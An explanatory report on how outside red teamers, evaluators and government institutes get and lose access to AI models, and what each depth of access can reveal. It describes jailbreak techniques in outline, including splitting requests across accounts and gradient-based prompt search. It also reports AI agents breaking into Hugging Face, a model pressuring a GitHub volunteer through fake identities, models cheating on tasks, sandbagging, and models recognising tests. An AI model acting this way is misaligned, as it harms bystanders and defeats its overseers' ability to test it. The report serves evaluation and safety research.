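# External red teamers' access to AI models, and how to keep providers from withdrawing it

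## Who tests AI models from outside, and who lets them in

Red teaming is trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. The companies that build AI models have their own red teams, and academics, non-profit organisations, specialist firms and government institutes do similar work from outside. An external red teamer, or outside tester, is anyone who tests a model without working for its provider, the company that controls access to it. The provider usually also trained the model.

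Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, follow a 2023 US executive order in defining red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in collaboration with the developer. They add that researchers also do it without authorisation. Much of the trouble over access starts with these unauthorised researchers, but researchers who work with the developer also have less secure access than it seems.

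### Red teaming and benchmark tests

A benchmark gives every model the same questions or tasks and scores the answers by a fixed rule, so anyone can compare the results. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 requests for help with a crime and count how many the model refuses. A red teamer, who has no fixed list, might take one of the refused requests and try to get the model to comply, perhaps by rewording it or by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces and sending each from a different account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that academic researchers demonstrated this splitting technique before anyone caught real attackers using it. They also compare good red teaming to penetration testing, in which hired attackers look for unexpected ways into a company's network and combine small weaknesses.

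Benchmarks become less useful over time because companies can train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, suggested this about tests on which everyone scores 95%. Red teaming is limited instead by the tester's skill, and the model may be capable of worse failures than any the tester finds. A team that finds nothing may have run out of time. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young for anyone to certify a system as safe.

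Some outside work fits neither description. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of its model that refuses nothing, and to score how much the answers would help a novice. OpenAI calls this "probing" and reserves the term "red teaming" for stress tests of particular safeguards.

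Red teaming differs from benchmarking in ways that matter for access. A benchmark run ends with its last item, while red teaming has no natural end and depends on trying again after each refusal. In the provider's logs, red teaming also looks much like the abuse the provider is trying to stop.

### The incidents of 2026

Demand for outside checks rose in 2026 after several incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) acted outside their instructions. In July, according to Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test and without human direction. Until recently, outside evaluators did much of their work on the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught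 the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). By October, California and dozens of countries wanted to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that auditors would not have enough to work with, because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute.

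### Three kinds of outside tester

An independent researcher has no arrangement with the provider and works through an ordinary customer account. Access depends on the terms of service that every user accepts on signing up. The researcher pays for usage personally or with funding from a university or grant. Large studies need thousands of requests through the API, the interface that lets a program send prompts to the model, and in 2024 Harrington and Vermeulen found the cost high enough to keep some researchers out. Some providers offered subsidised access, but they chose who got it and so could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less.

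Terms of service are poorly suited to red teaming. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that, as of early 2025, company policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (get the model to break its own safety rules), even to assess threats to US national security. Yet most outside testing depends on ordinary user access, which Brundage and colleagues found is all that most evaluators get.

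Only independent researchers can do some things well. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, says that there are many of them, and that they have a wider range of expertise, are free from conflicts of interest, and act quickly when a new problem appears. An ordinary account is also useful for testing whether a provider catches abusive customers, because special treatment would spoil the test, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

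An evaluator is an organisation that tests models under an agreement with the provider. METR, a non-profit, is probably the best known; Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models and SecureBio on biological risks. These organisations are small. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. Evaluators and providers negotiate a new contract for access each time and almost always keep it confidential, so outsiders rarely learn what it allows.

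Evaluators under contract get access that no account offers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A few evaluators have since become embedded, which means they work inside the provider for a set period. Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like" access in October, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six would spend four months inside OpenAI. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of.

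Philanthropists and AI companies pay for this work. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or free use of its models, regardless of what they find. Some assessors decline it, which makes them less dependent on the company, but they still need its consent to access the next model.

Government institutes are the third kind of outside tester. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public money; its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

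Governments have no right of entry in these arrangements. A government institute, like a private evaluator, negotiates an agreement with the company, which takes part voluntarily. The terms can be tight. Anthropic gave the UK institute less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, also made an agreement with a private company, Scale AI, to test models. Developers who went to Scale could choose whether to share their results with the government.

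The phrase "third party" has more than one meaning here. OpenAI uses it for evaluators under contract with the company. Harrington and Vermeulen call testers whom the developer has authorised "second parties", and reserve "third party" for those who are fully independent of the developer. A company that promises third-party testing may therefore not mean testing by independent researchers.

### Closed models and downloadable weights

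Testers depend on the provider of a closed model because it keeps the model's weights on servers it controls. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Testers need an account in good standing to send prompts to the provider's servers and receive answers. If the provider closes the account, testing stops at once because the tester has no other copy of the model.

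The provider also decides which model runs behind the interface and can change it from one day to the next, so a tester can keep an account and still lose access to the model under test. Brundage and colleagues report mid-evaluation updates that invalidated earlier results, and providers that switched to weaker versions of a model at busy times without telling anyone.

When a model's weights are downloadable, a tester can copy the file, run it on a computer of their choice, and repeat the same test on the same model years later. The file usually comes with a licence that sets conditions on its use. If the company revokes the licence, further use may become unlawful, and a careful university might well tell its researchers to stop, but revocation does not erase the tester's copy.

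A downloaded model file contains only one version of a model and gives the holder no right to the next. It also leaves out the filters and monitoring that the provider uses in its own products. Serious tests can also need more computing power than most outsiders have. Before releasing its downloadable model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as the company could make it, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It then asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the experiment, because few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and skill to repeat it.

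### Permission, legal protection, access and publication

Discussions of outside testing often confuse four things, none of which guarantees any of the others. Permission to test means that the provider's rules allow the test. Protection from being sued means that the provider has promised not to sue, or that the law would defeat its claim if it did. Continued access means that the tester can keep using the model. Freedom to publish means that the tester can share the results without the provider's consent.

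A safe harbor is a provider's promise that researchers may test its models in good faith without being sued. Some safe harbors also protect the researcher's account, and a hypothetical case shows why that matters. A provider announces that researchers may try to jailbreak its chatbot and that it will not sue anyone who does so in good faith. A doctoral student spends two weeks trying to get the model to write working malware, and succeeds in three of forty attempts. The next day, an automatic filter flags the account as a likely criminal's and shuts it down. The student has broken no rule, and the provider has kept both promises, because the announcement did not cover account access. But the student can no longer find out what set the three successful attempts apart, or check whether the provider's eventual fix works.

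Evaluators under contract have written permission, but they usually give up control over publication. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. The company has published contract excerpts that treat all outputs from unreleased models as confidential and require assessors to get its written approval before publishing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

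Even an evaluator with unusually deep access may be unable to publish its evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Readers can therefore see what METR concluded but must take much of the reasoning on trust. The doctoral student, by contrast, never signed a confidentiality agreement and so could publish all forty transcripts the next morning.

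## What testers can find at each depth of access

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, companies that let outsiders audit their leading closed models gave them little more than black-box access, which lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough for a rigorous audit.

Casper and colleagues mainly argued that prompting a model can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. They added that a black-box tester cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it, and can rarely say why a failure happened. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They therefore asked for white-box access, the ability to inspect or alter a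 model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should get at least black-box access, because querying a system shows how it would behave in practice, works with any system design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some kinds of deeper access more clearly than others.

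### Answers only

A tester with an ordinary account can find out whether a member of the public could get the product to do something harmful with all its filters running. Deeper access would not answer that question any better, because a real attacker would have to get past the filters too.

Black-box testers can type in jailbreaks by hand, or they can have a second model write thousands of variants of a prompt and keep the ones that work best. They can also develop attacks on a model with downloadable weights and then try them on a closed model. Casper and colleagues describe attacks that researchers computed on an open model and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

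This tester can learn very little from a refusal. The model may have declined, or a filter may have blocked the request or the answer. If the filter is the only safeguard, anyone who bypasses it can get the model to comply. A refusal also doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. But this access adds almost no security risk for the provider, since every customer already has it.

### A version with safeguards off

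A provider can help testers measure what a model can do by switching off its filters or supplying a version that refuses less. The testers still see only inputs and outputs. UK AISI worked this way when it tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks).

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range easier than Zero Energy that involves a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI. Zero Energy has stronger security controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges,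 Zero Energy had no weak path built in for models to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

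The test conditions limit what anyone can conclude about real attacks. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI had released it, with the model's cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect how the model performs in public use, where the safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public would have to get past both the safeguards and whoever was defending the network.

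Even so, the result is strong evidence of capability, and the institute got it without looking inside the model. When a model succeeds at something dangerous, its behaviour is enough to show that it can. Casper and colleagues' argument applies more strongly to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model may have lacked the skill, or the institute may not have found the prompts and tools needed to bring it out, and no one can tell which from the outputs alone.

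### The model's written reasoning

A tester who can read a model's chain of thought has some evidence of why it gave its answer, which matters most when the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to tell testing from real use and to behave differently in each, for instance more safely in the test. A model that had this ability and was also capable of deception could appear harmless throughout an evaluation. A tester who saw only its answers would report no problems, but one who could read its reasoning might find a comment that the scenario looks staged.

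Testers also look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. Much of what researchers know about it comes from reading models' reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS. In 2025 METR had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging, and it found many cases of the model cheating on tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*.

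METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" rather than relying on the model's reasoning alone, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Testers need this kind of assurance because a company could have trained a model, on purpose or by accident, to keep suspicious thoughts out of its reasoning, in which case the transcripts would not reveal misbehavior.

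Written reasoning also may not closely follow the computation that produces an answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how they had reached them. So an admission in the reasoning is strong evidence, but the absence of one is weaker evidence. IAPS warns that competition could push developers towards designs without human-readable reasoning, in which case both testers and the provider's own staff would lose this level of access.

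Raw reasoning is more sensitive than answers, since a competitor could use it as training material.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The tester supplies the examples and gets back an altered model to question. This helps testers tell whether the original model can't do something or just refuses to. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them often remains in the model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training.

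If a provider lets customers fine-tune a model or releases its weights, attackers can fine-tune it too, so fine-tuning by testers also approximates a real threat. For this reason, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model.

Fine-tuning results can be hard to interpret. A fine-tuned model is no longer the one the provider sells, and the new examples may have taught it the ability that the tester hoped to uncover. If thirty examples that barely touch a subject are enough to produce fluent instructions on it, the ability was probably there already, but a tester who used thirty thousand couldn't be sure. Failure to produce the ability is also ambiguous, because the tester may have chosen the wrong settings, which developers may spend weeks or months getting right. Casper and colleagues give this as a reason for companies to share their code and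 settings with auditors.

The provider can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did for customers of GPT-3.5. But the provider's servers then hold a copy of the model without its safety training, and somebody has to control access to that copy and delete it afterwards.

### Weights and internal activations

Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes as it processes an input. A tester who has these and the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change the output.

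Gradients make the search for jailbreaks much more efficient. The tester picks an output the model should never give, such as the opening words of a compliant answer to a forbidden request. A program then uses them to estimate which substitutions in the prompt would make that output more likely, tries the best candidates, keeps whichever works best and repeats. The resulting prompt is often gibberish, so a person trying plausible sentences would almost certainly never find it. A tester can also alter the model's activations directly instead of changing the prompt. Casper and colleagues expect this to expose some problems that are hard to reach through words, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

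White-box access may also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the tester can look for pandering in a few hundred conversations. White-box access also lets the tester train a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activations alone, whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier does better than chance, the model probably holds no information about the user's politics that it could use to pander.

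"No classifier" is a demanding condition, though, because a tester can only try some classifiers. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that these methods were imperfect and that nobody had thoroughly analysed a large model's workings. Apollo Research now lists white-box access among the things evaluators need because of evaluation awareness. It carries out such evaluations itself and so has an interest in the matter, but the reasoning is sound. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, more tests of its behaviour will not reveal the problem.

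The security cost is highest here. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and no provider can take it back.

### Checkpoints and training records

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Evaluators have usually tested only the last checkpoint, because it is the version the public will use and small organisations have little time to test earlier ones.

A model can be dangerous before release. Companies use unreleased models for their own work, and a model can misbehave during training, so a test in the final week before release comes too late for either problem. Apollo Research made this argument about the Hugging Face break-in.

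Results also go out of date quickly. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts when UK AISI tested it, up from 3 for the earlier version. With ten attempts each, that increase could be luck. The newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial control range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that the model had improved under an unchanged name.

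Third, access to earlier checkpoints can help testers trace where a behaviour came from. Suppose an early checkpoint lies to its users in 8% of test conversations and the final one in none. Training may have made the model honest or taught it to recognise the test. A tester who has only the final checkpoint sees no lying, and so has no reason to ask why it stopped. With ten checkpoints, the tester can look for the point at which the lying stopped, then read the training records to see what the company was rewarding at the time.

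Outsiders can check some of the claims companies make only if they have the training records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, says that the processes used to train its models were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced severe misalignment that nobody had noticed. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn. But it argues that working out how a model came to scheme takes different skills from building one, and that an outside group could use those skills at several companies. Such a group could read the sensitive records and publish only its conclusion.

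UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Its suggested triggers include a model in training beating the previous best on general benchmarks, new tools or other major updates after release, and outside advances that let users get more out of a model. This would catch more than a single test before release, but providers would have to share unfinished models and details of their training methods, which are among the things competitors would most like to have.

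### Internal documents and staff

Some important questions are about the company rather than the model. From August to October 2026, for example, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

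METR based its main estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain.

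An outsider could have plotted the scores of released models, but further analysis required internal data, including results from unreleased models. Anthropic's private documents also differed from its public ones. Its public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 also seemed plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

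A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgement that nobody could have reached just by prompting a chatbot.

This is good evidence for Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access. It gives less support to their argument for white-box access, because METR used records and interviews rather than weights, and UK AISI used model behaviour.

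*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that even at this depth, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The security risk also differs here, since an evaluator who has read the company's forecasts and research results will still know them afterward.

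### Time, computing budget and repeat access

Deeper access does not help testers much in finding failures that are merely rare. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each independent trial of a certain kind of task. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who runs 100 trials of a task that the model fails once in a thousand times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failure and reporting that nothing went wrong. If customers give the model that task a million times a day, it will fail about a thousand times a day.

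| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 10 trials | In 100 trials | In 1,000 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

As a rule of thumb, a tester needs about 3/p trials for a 95% chance of seeing a rare failure that occurs with probability p per trial. By the same rule, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be reasonably confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

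A few thousand short prompts are cheap to run, but long agent tasks are expensive. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and duration on Zero Energy, the 299 runs needed to catch a one-in-a-hundred event would cost about $50,000 and take about 4,600 hours. Cyber evaluators therefore work with small samples, which can miss even common events. If Claude Mythos Preview's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, as its 3 successes in 10 attempts suggest, a tester who could afford only three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no successes.

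Longer runs also cost more, so testers can afford fewer of them with the same money. UK AISI ran some older models 15 times with a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), but only 5 times with 100 million. It has since released a tool that keeps an evaluation going only where the results are not yet precise enough.

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing, but a good red teamer changes the approach after each refusal, so p rises as the tester learns. Learning this way takes time more than money. Test periods before release have ranged from less than a week to more than 20 business days, and in a short one the tester may still be fixing bugs in the test when access ends. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly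 on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Running more trials cannot make up for evaluation awareness. If a model recognises every trial as a test and never misbehaves when it does, ten thousand trials will reveal no more misbehaviour than ten, however often the model misbehaves in real use. Testers need deeper access to the model to address this problem.

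Testers also need repeat access to check whether fixes work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this and would need access again to do so.

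### Keeping deeper access secure

Providers have good reason to be careful. Someone who stole an evaluator's login to a model with its safeguards off would have the same access UK AISI had on Zero Energy, and stolen weights would be worse. Testing can also harm uninvolved people. According to Anthropic, its Claude Mythos 5 model created fake identities during a UK AISI test and used them to pressure a real volunteer on GitHub, the code-sharing site, to approve malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm. In October, UK AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

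Casper and colleagues proposed ways to give testers deep access while keeping the weights on the provider's servers. One is an interface that lets testers run any white-box analysis but not copy the model. Another is to have testers develop their tests on a mock model, which the provider then runs on the real one. A third is a secure room at the company, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites.

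None of these safeguards fully prevents leaks. A tester who can request enough internal values may be able to reconstruct the weights from them, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. Casper and colleagues called the design of interfaces for such requests an open area of research. They also noted that AI companies already trust their own employees with the same secrets and regularly recruit from one another. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement may be less likely to leak them than an employee.

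Evaluators need to keep their tests private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a test set stays useful only while the developer has not seen it. A tester who runs private questions on the provider's servers has to trust the provider not to read them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also want safeguards for remote evaluations to protect both sides.

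### When access does not produce evidence

By September 2026, several leading companies had promised to let evaluators see their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, published that month, asks how to ensure that the results will be useful. METR's work gives some reason to worry that they may not be.

In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the argument depended on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but on other grounds, including its own tests of the model. Access let METR see the survey's weaknesses but not strengthen the survey, because an evaluator who reads a company's files finds only what the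 company chose to measure.

Testers ran into a similar limit during the eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Publishing every page would have let readers judge the evidence themselves, but they might well have been just as uncertain.

METR could not have found the miscounted answer from outside, so none of this is an argument for less access. It does mean that readers need to know what a tester saw before they can judge the conclusions, as Casper and colleagues had also urged. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) open *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by telling readers that their review for METR was relatively lightweight and that they worked from a single document, Anthropic's internal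 version of the report.

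## How independent researchers lose their accounts

A provider may be able to close an independent researcher's account on suspicion alone. Suppose a university linguist wants to know whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Zulu as in English. She writes 600 requests, translates them, and sends them through the API from the account she already uses to label 40,000 old court records for another project.

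*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found weaknesses in AI models when they are used in less common languages. It proposes that providers promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers, and describes what has happened to researchers without such promises.

### The terms

The linguist probably breaks the rules with her first prompt. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, users may not intentionally bypass the guardrails in its products, for instance by jailbreaking, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, ban attempts to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its 2025 agreement for businesses and API customers uses nearly the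 same words. A ChatGPT subscription would not help her either, because individual users may not extract output automatically.

Testers can ask Anthropic for authorisation. In a few sensitive fields, users who meet the criteria can also get access with adjusted safeguards by applying to a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program. The policy also permits security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. This covers using Claude to look for security holes in one's own company's network, but not looking for them in Claude, which belongs to Anthropic.

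OpenAI's terms for individuals contain no exception for research. In 2024, after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, the company extended its safe harbor to some academic work on model safety, but a promise not to sue does not stop OpenAI from suspending a researcher's account.

The linguist may well face no consequences for a while. Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. But under OpenAI's terms, failing to enforce a rule does not waive the company's right to enforce it later. She could run similar tests for two years without trouble and lose her account in the third.

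### The flag and the closure

Providers watch for misuse with automated systems, and some add human reviewers. Harrington and Vermeulen note that the linguist looks like any malicious user to these systems and reviewers. But monitoring also catches actual malicious users, such as a hacking group that OpenAI and Microsoft detected from its members' requests. A provider would struggle to justify ignoring several hundred requests for help with explosives because they were in Zulu.

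Providers can make an exception when they know who is testing. For a public red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied models through interfaces that allowed a high volume of requests and would not ban anyone for inappropriate prompts. But the organisers controlled the setting. Participants worked on secure laptops and had a set process for disclosing what they found. The linguist, by contrast, is working from her office, and the provider knows little more about her than her email address and her credit card.

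Once a researcher comes under suspicion, Anthropic says it "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". It does not commit to warning her first. The milder measures can also damage a study. If the provider limits the account after request 300 without telling her, she may record more refusals in the second half of the test and attribute them to the model. If she later learns of the limit, she may have to discard all the results that came after it.

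OpenAI's conditions are somewhat stricter, at least on paper. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access if it determines that a user has broken the terms, that the law requires it, or that the use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. The company promises notice before closing an inactive account or discontinuing a service, but not before closing an account for misuse.

Some suspensions are errors. OpenAI once reported on its status page that a fault had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". It restored them, then dealt with the effects on subscriptions and credits. A user affected by such a fault can't easily tell it from a deliberate ban.

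### What goes with the account

When the account closes, the Zulu study and the labelling of the court records both stop, even though the labelling broke no rule. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, some of the people who proposed the safe harbor argue that this risk alone may deter researchers, because they depend on the same accounts for other work.

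A researcher can also lose any work she has not saved elsewhere, because OpenAI reserves the right to delete accounts as well as suspend them. Its terms exclude compensation for lost data wherever the law allows, and cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the preceding 12 months. Subscription payments are not refundable unless the law requires it. Such terms are common for consumer software, but consumers seldom have a year of research that depends on their account.

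Opening a second account after a ban makes matters worse. Anthropic forbids banned users to get around the ban with a new or existing account, and forbids anyone else to give them access. A colleague who used her own login to finish the court records for the linguist could therefore lose her account too. Longpre and colleagues also mention blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses.

Anthropic's ban on using multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around guardrails restricts some research. An independent researcher who wants to test whether Anthropic would notice a forbidden task split across accounts needs its permission first, and asking alerts the company to the test.

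### Reasons and appeals

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. The researchers could not find out what criteria companies used in appeals, or whether they ever reinstated an account because the work had been in the public interest.

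OpenAI still lets users appeal through its support team. A passage of its usage policies reproduced by ConductAtlas allows appeals "if you think we have made a mistake". This is useful to someone wrongly flagged as a criminal by a filter, but less useful to the linguist, because she did try to get past the safety measures. Even if she is completely honest, she can lose the appeal unless the reviewer accepts research as an excuse.

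The terms also set no deadline for a decision. An individual user in the United States who wants to take the dispute further must first spend up to 60 days trying to settle it informally. The user must then go to arbitration, unless they opted out of it within 30 days of opening the account. A conference deadline would probably have passed by then.

Midjourney's users have even fewer safeguards. ConductAtlas reads the company's current terms as giving them no contractual protection against arbitrary termination, no guaranteed appeal and no refund.

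### The Midjourney bans

Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research, and they call Midjourney "the most prolific". Midjourney's banned users have also spoken the most openly.

In late 2023 Reid Southen, an artist who has worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*, tried an early version of Midjourney's sixth model. He found that short prompts about well-known films produced images nearly identical to shots from them. He then worked with Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry. Their article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, reports that they found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games in two weeks. The single word "screencap" was enough to produce apparently infringing pictures.

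Southen told VentureBeat that Midjourney had banned him three times, costing him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his investigating and posting the results. His article with Marcus describes a first ban, a second after he opened a new account, and then the loss of two more accounts, which may make four bans. According to the article, Midjourney refunded none of the subscriptions.

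Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently added a clause to its terms forbidding users to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". Users who did so could face legal action or a permanent ban. This clause could make Southen's kind of test impossible to run within the rules, because the only way to find out whether a prompt yields a copy of a film frame is to enter it. In another passage, the company warned users whose knowing infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

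Marcus and Southen suspect that Midjourney was trying to suppress their findings. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits ordinary enforcement, because Southen told the company who had made the pictures, and how, by posting them.

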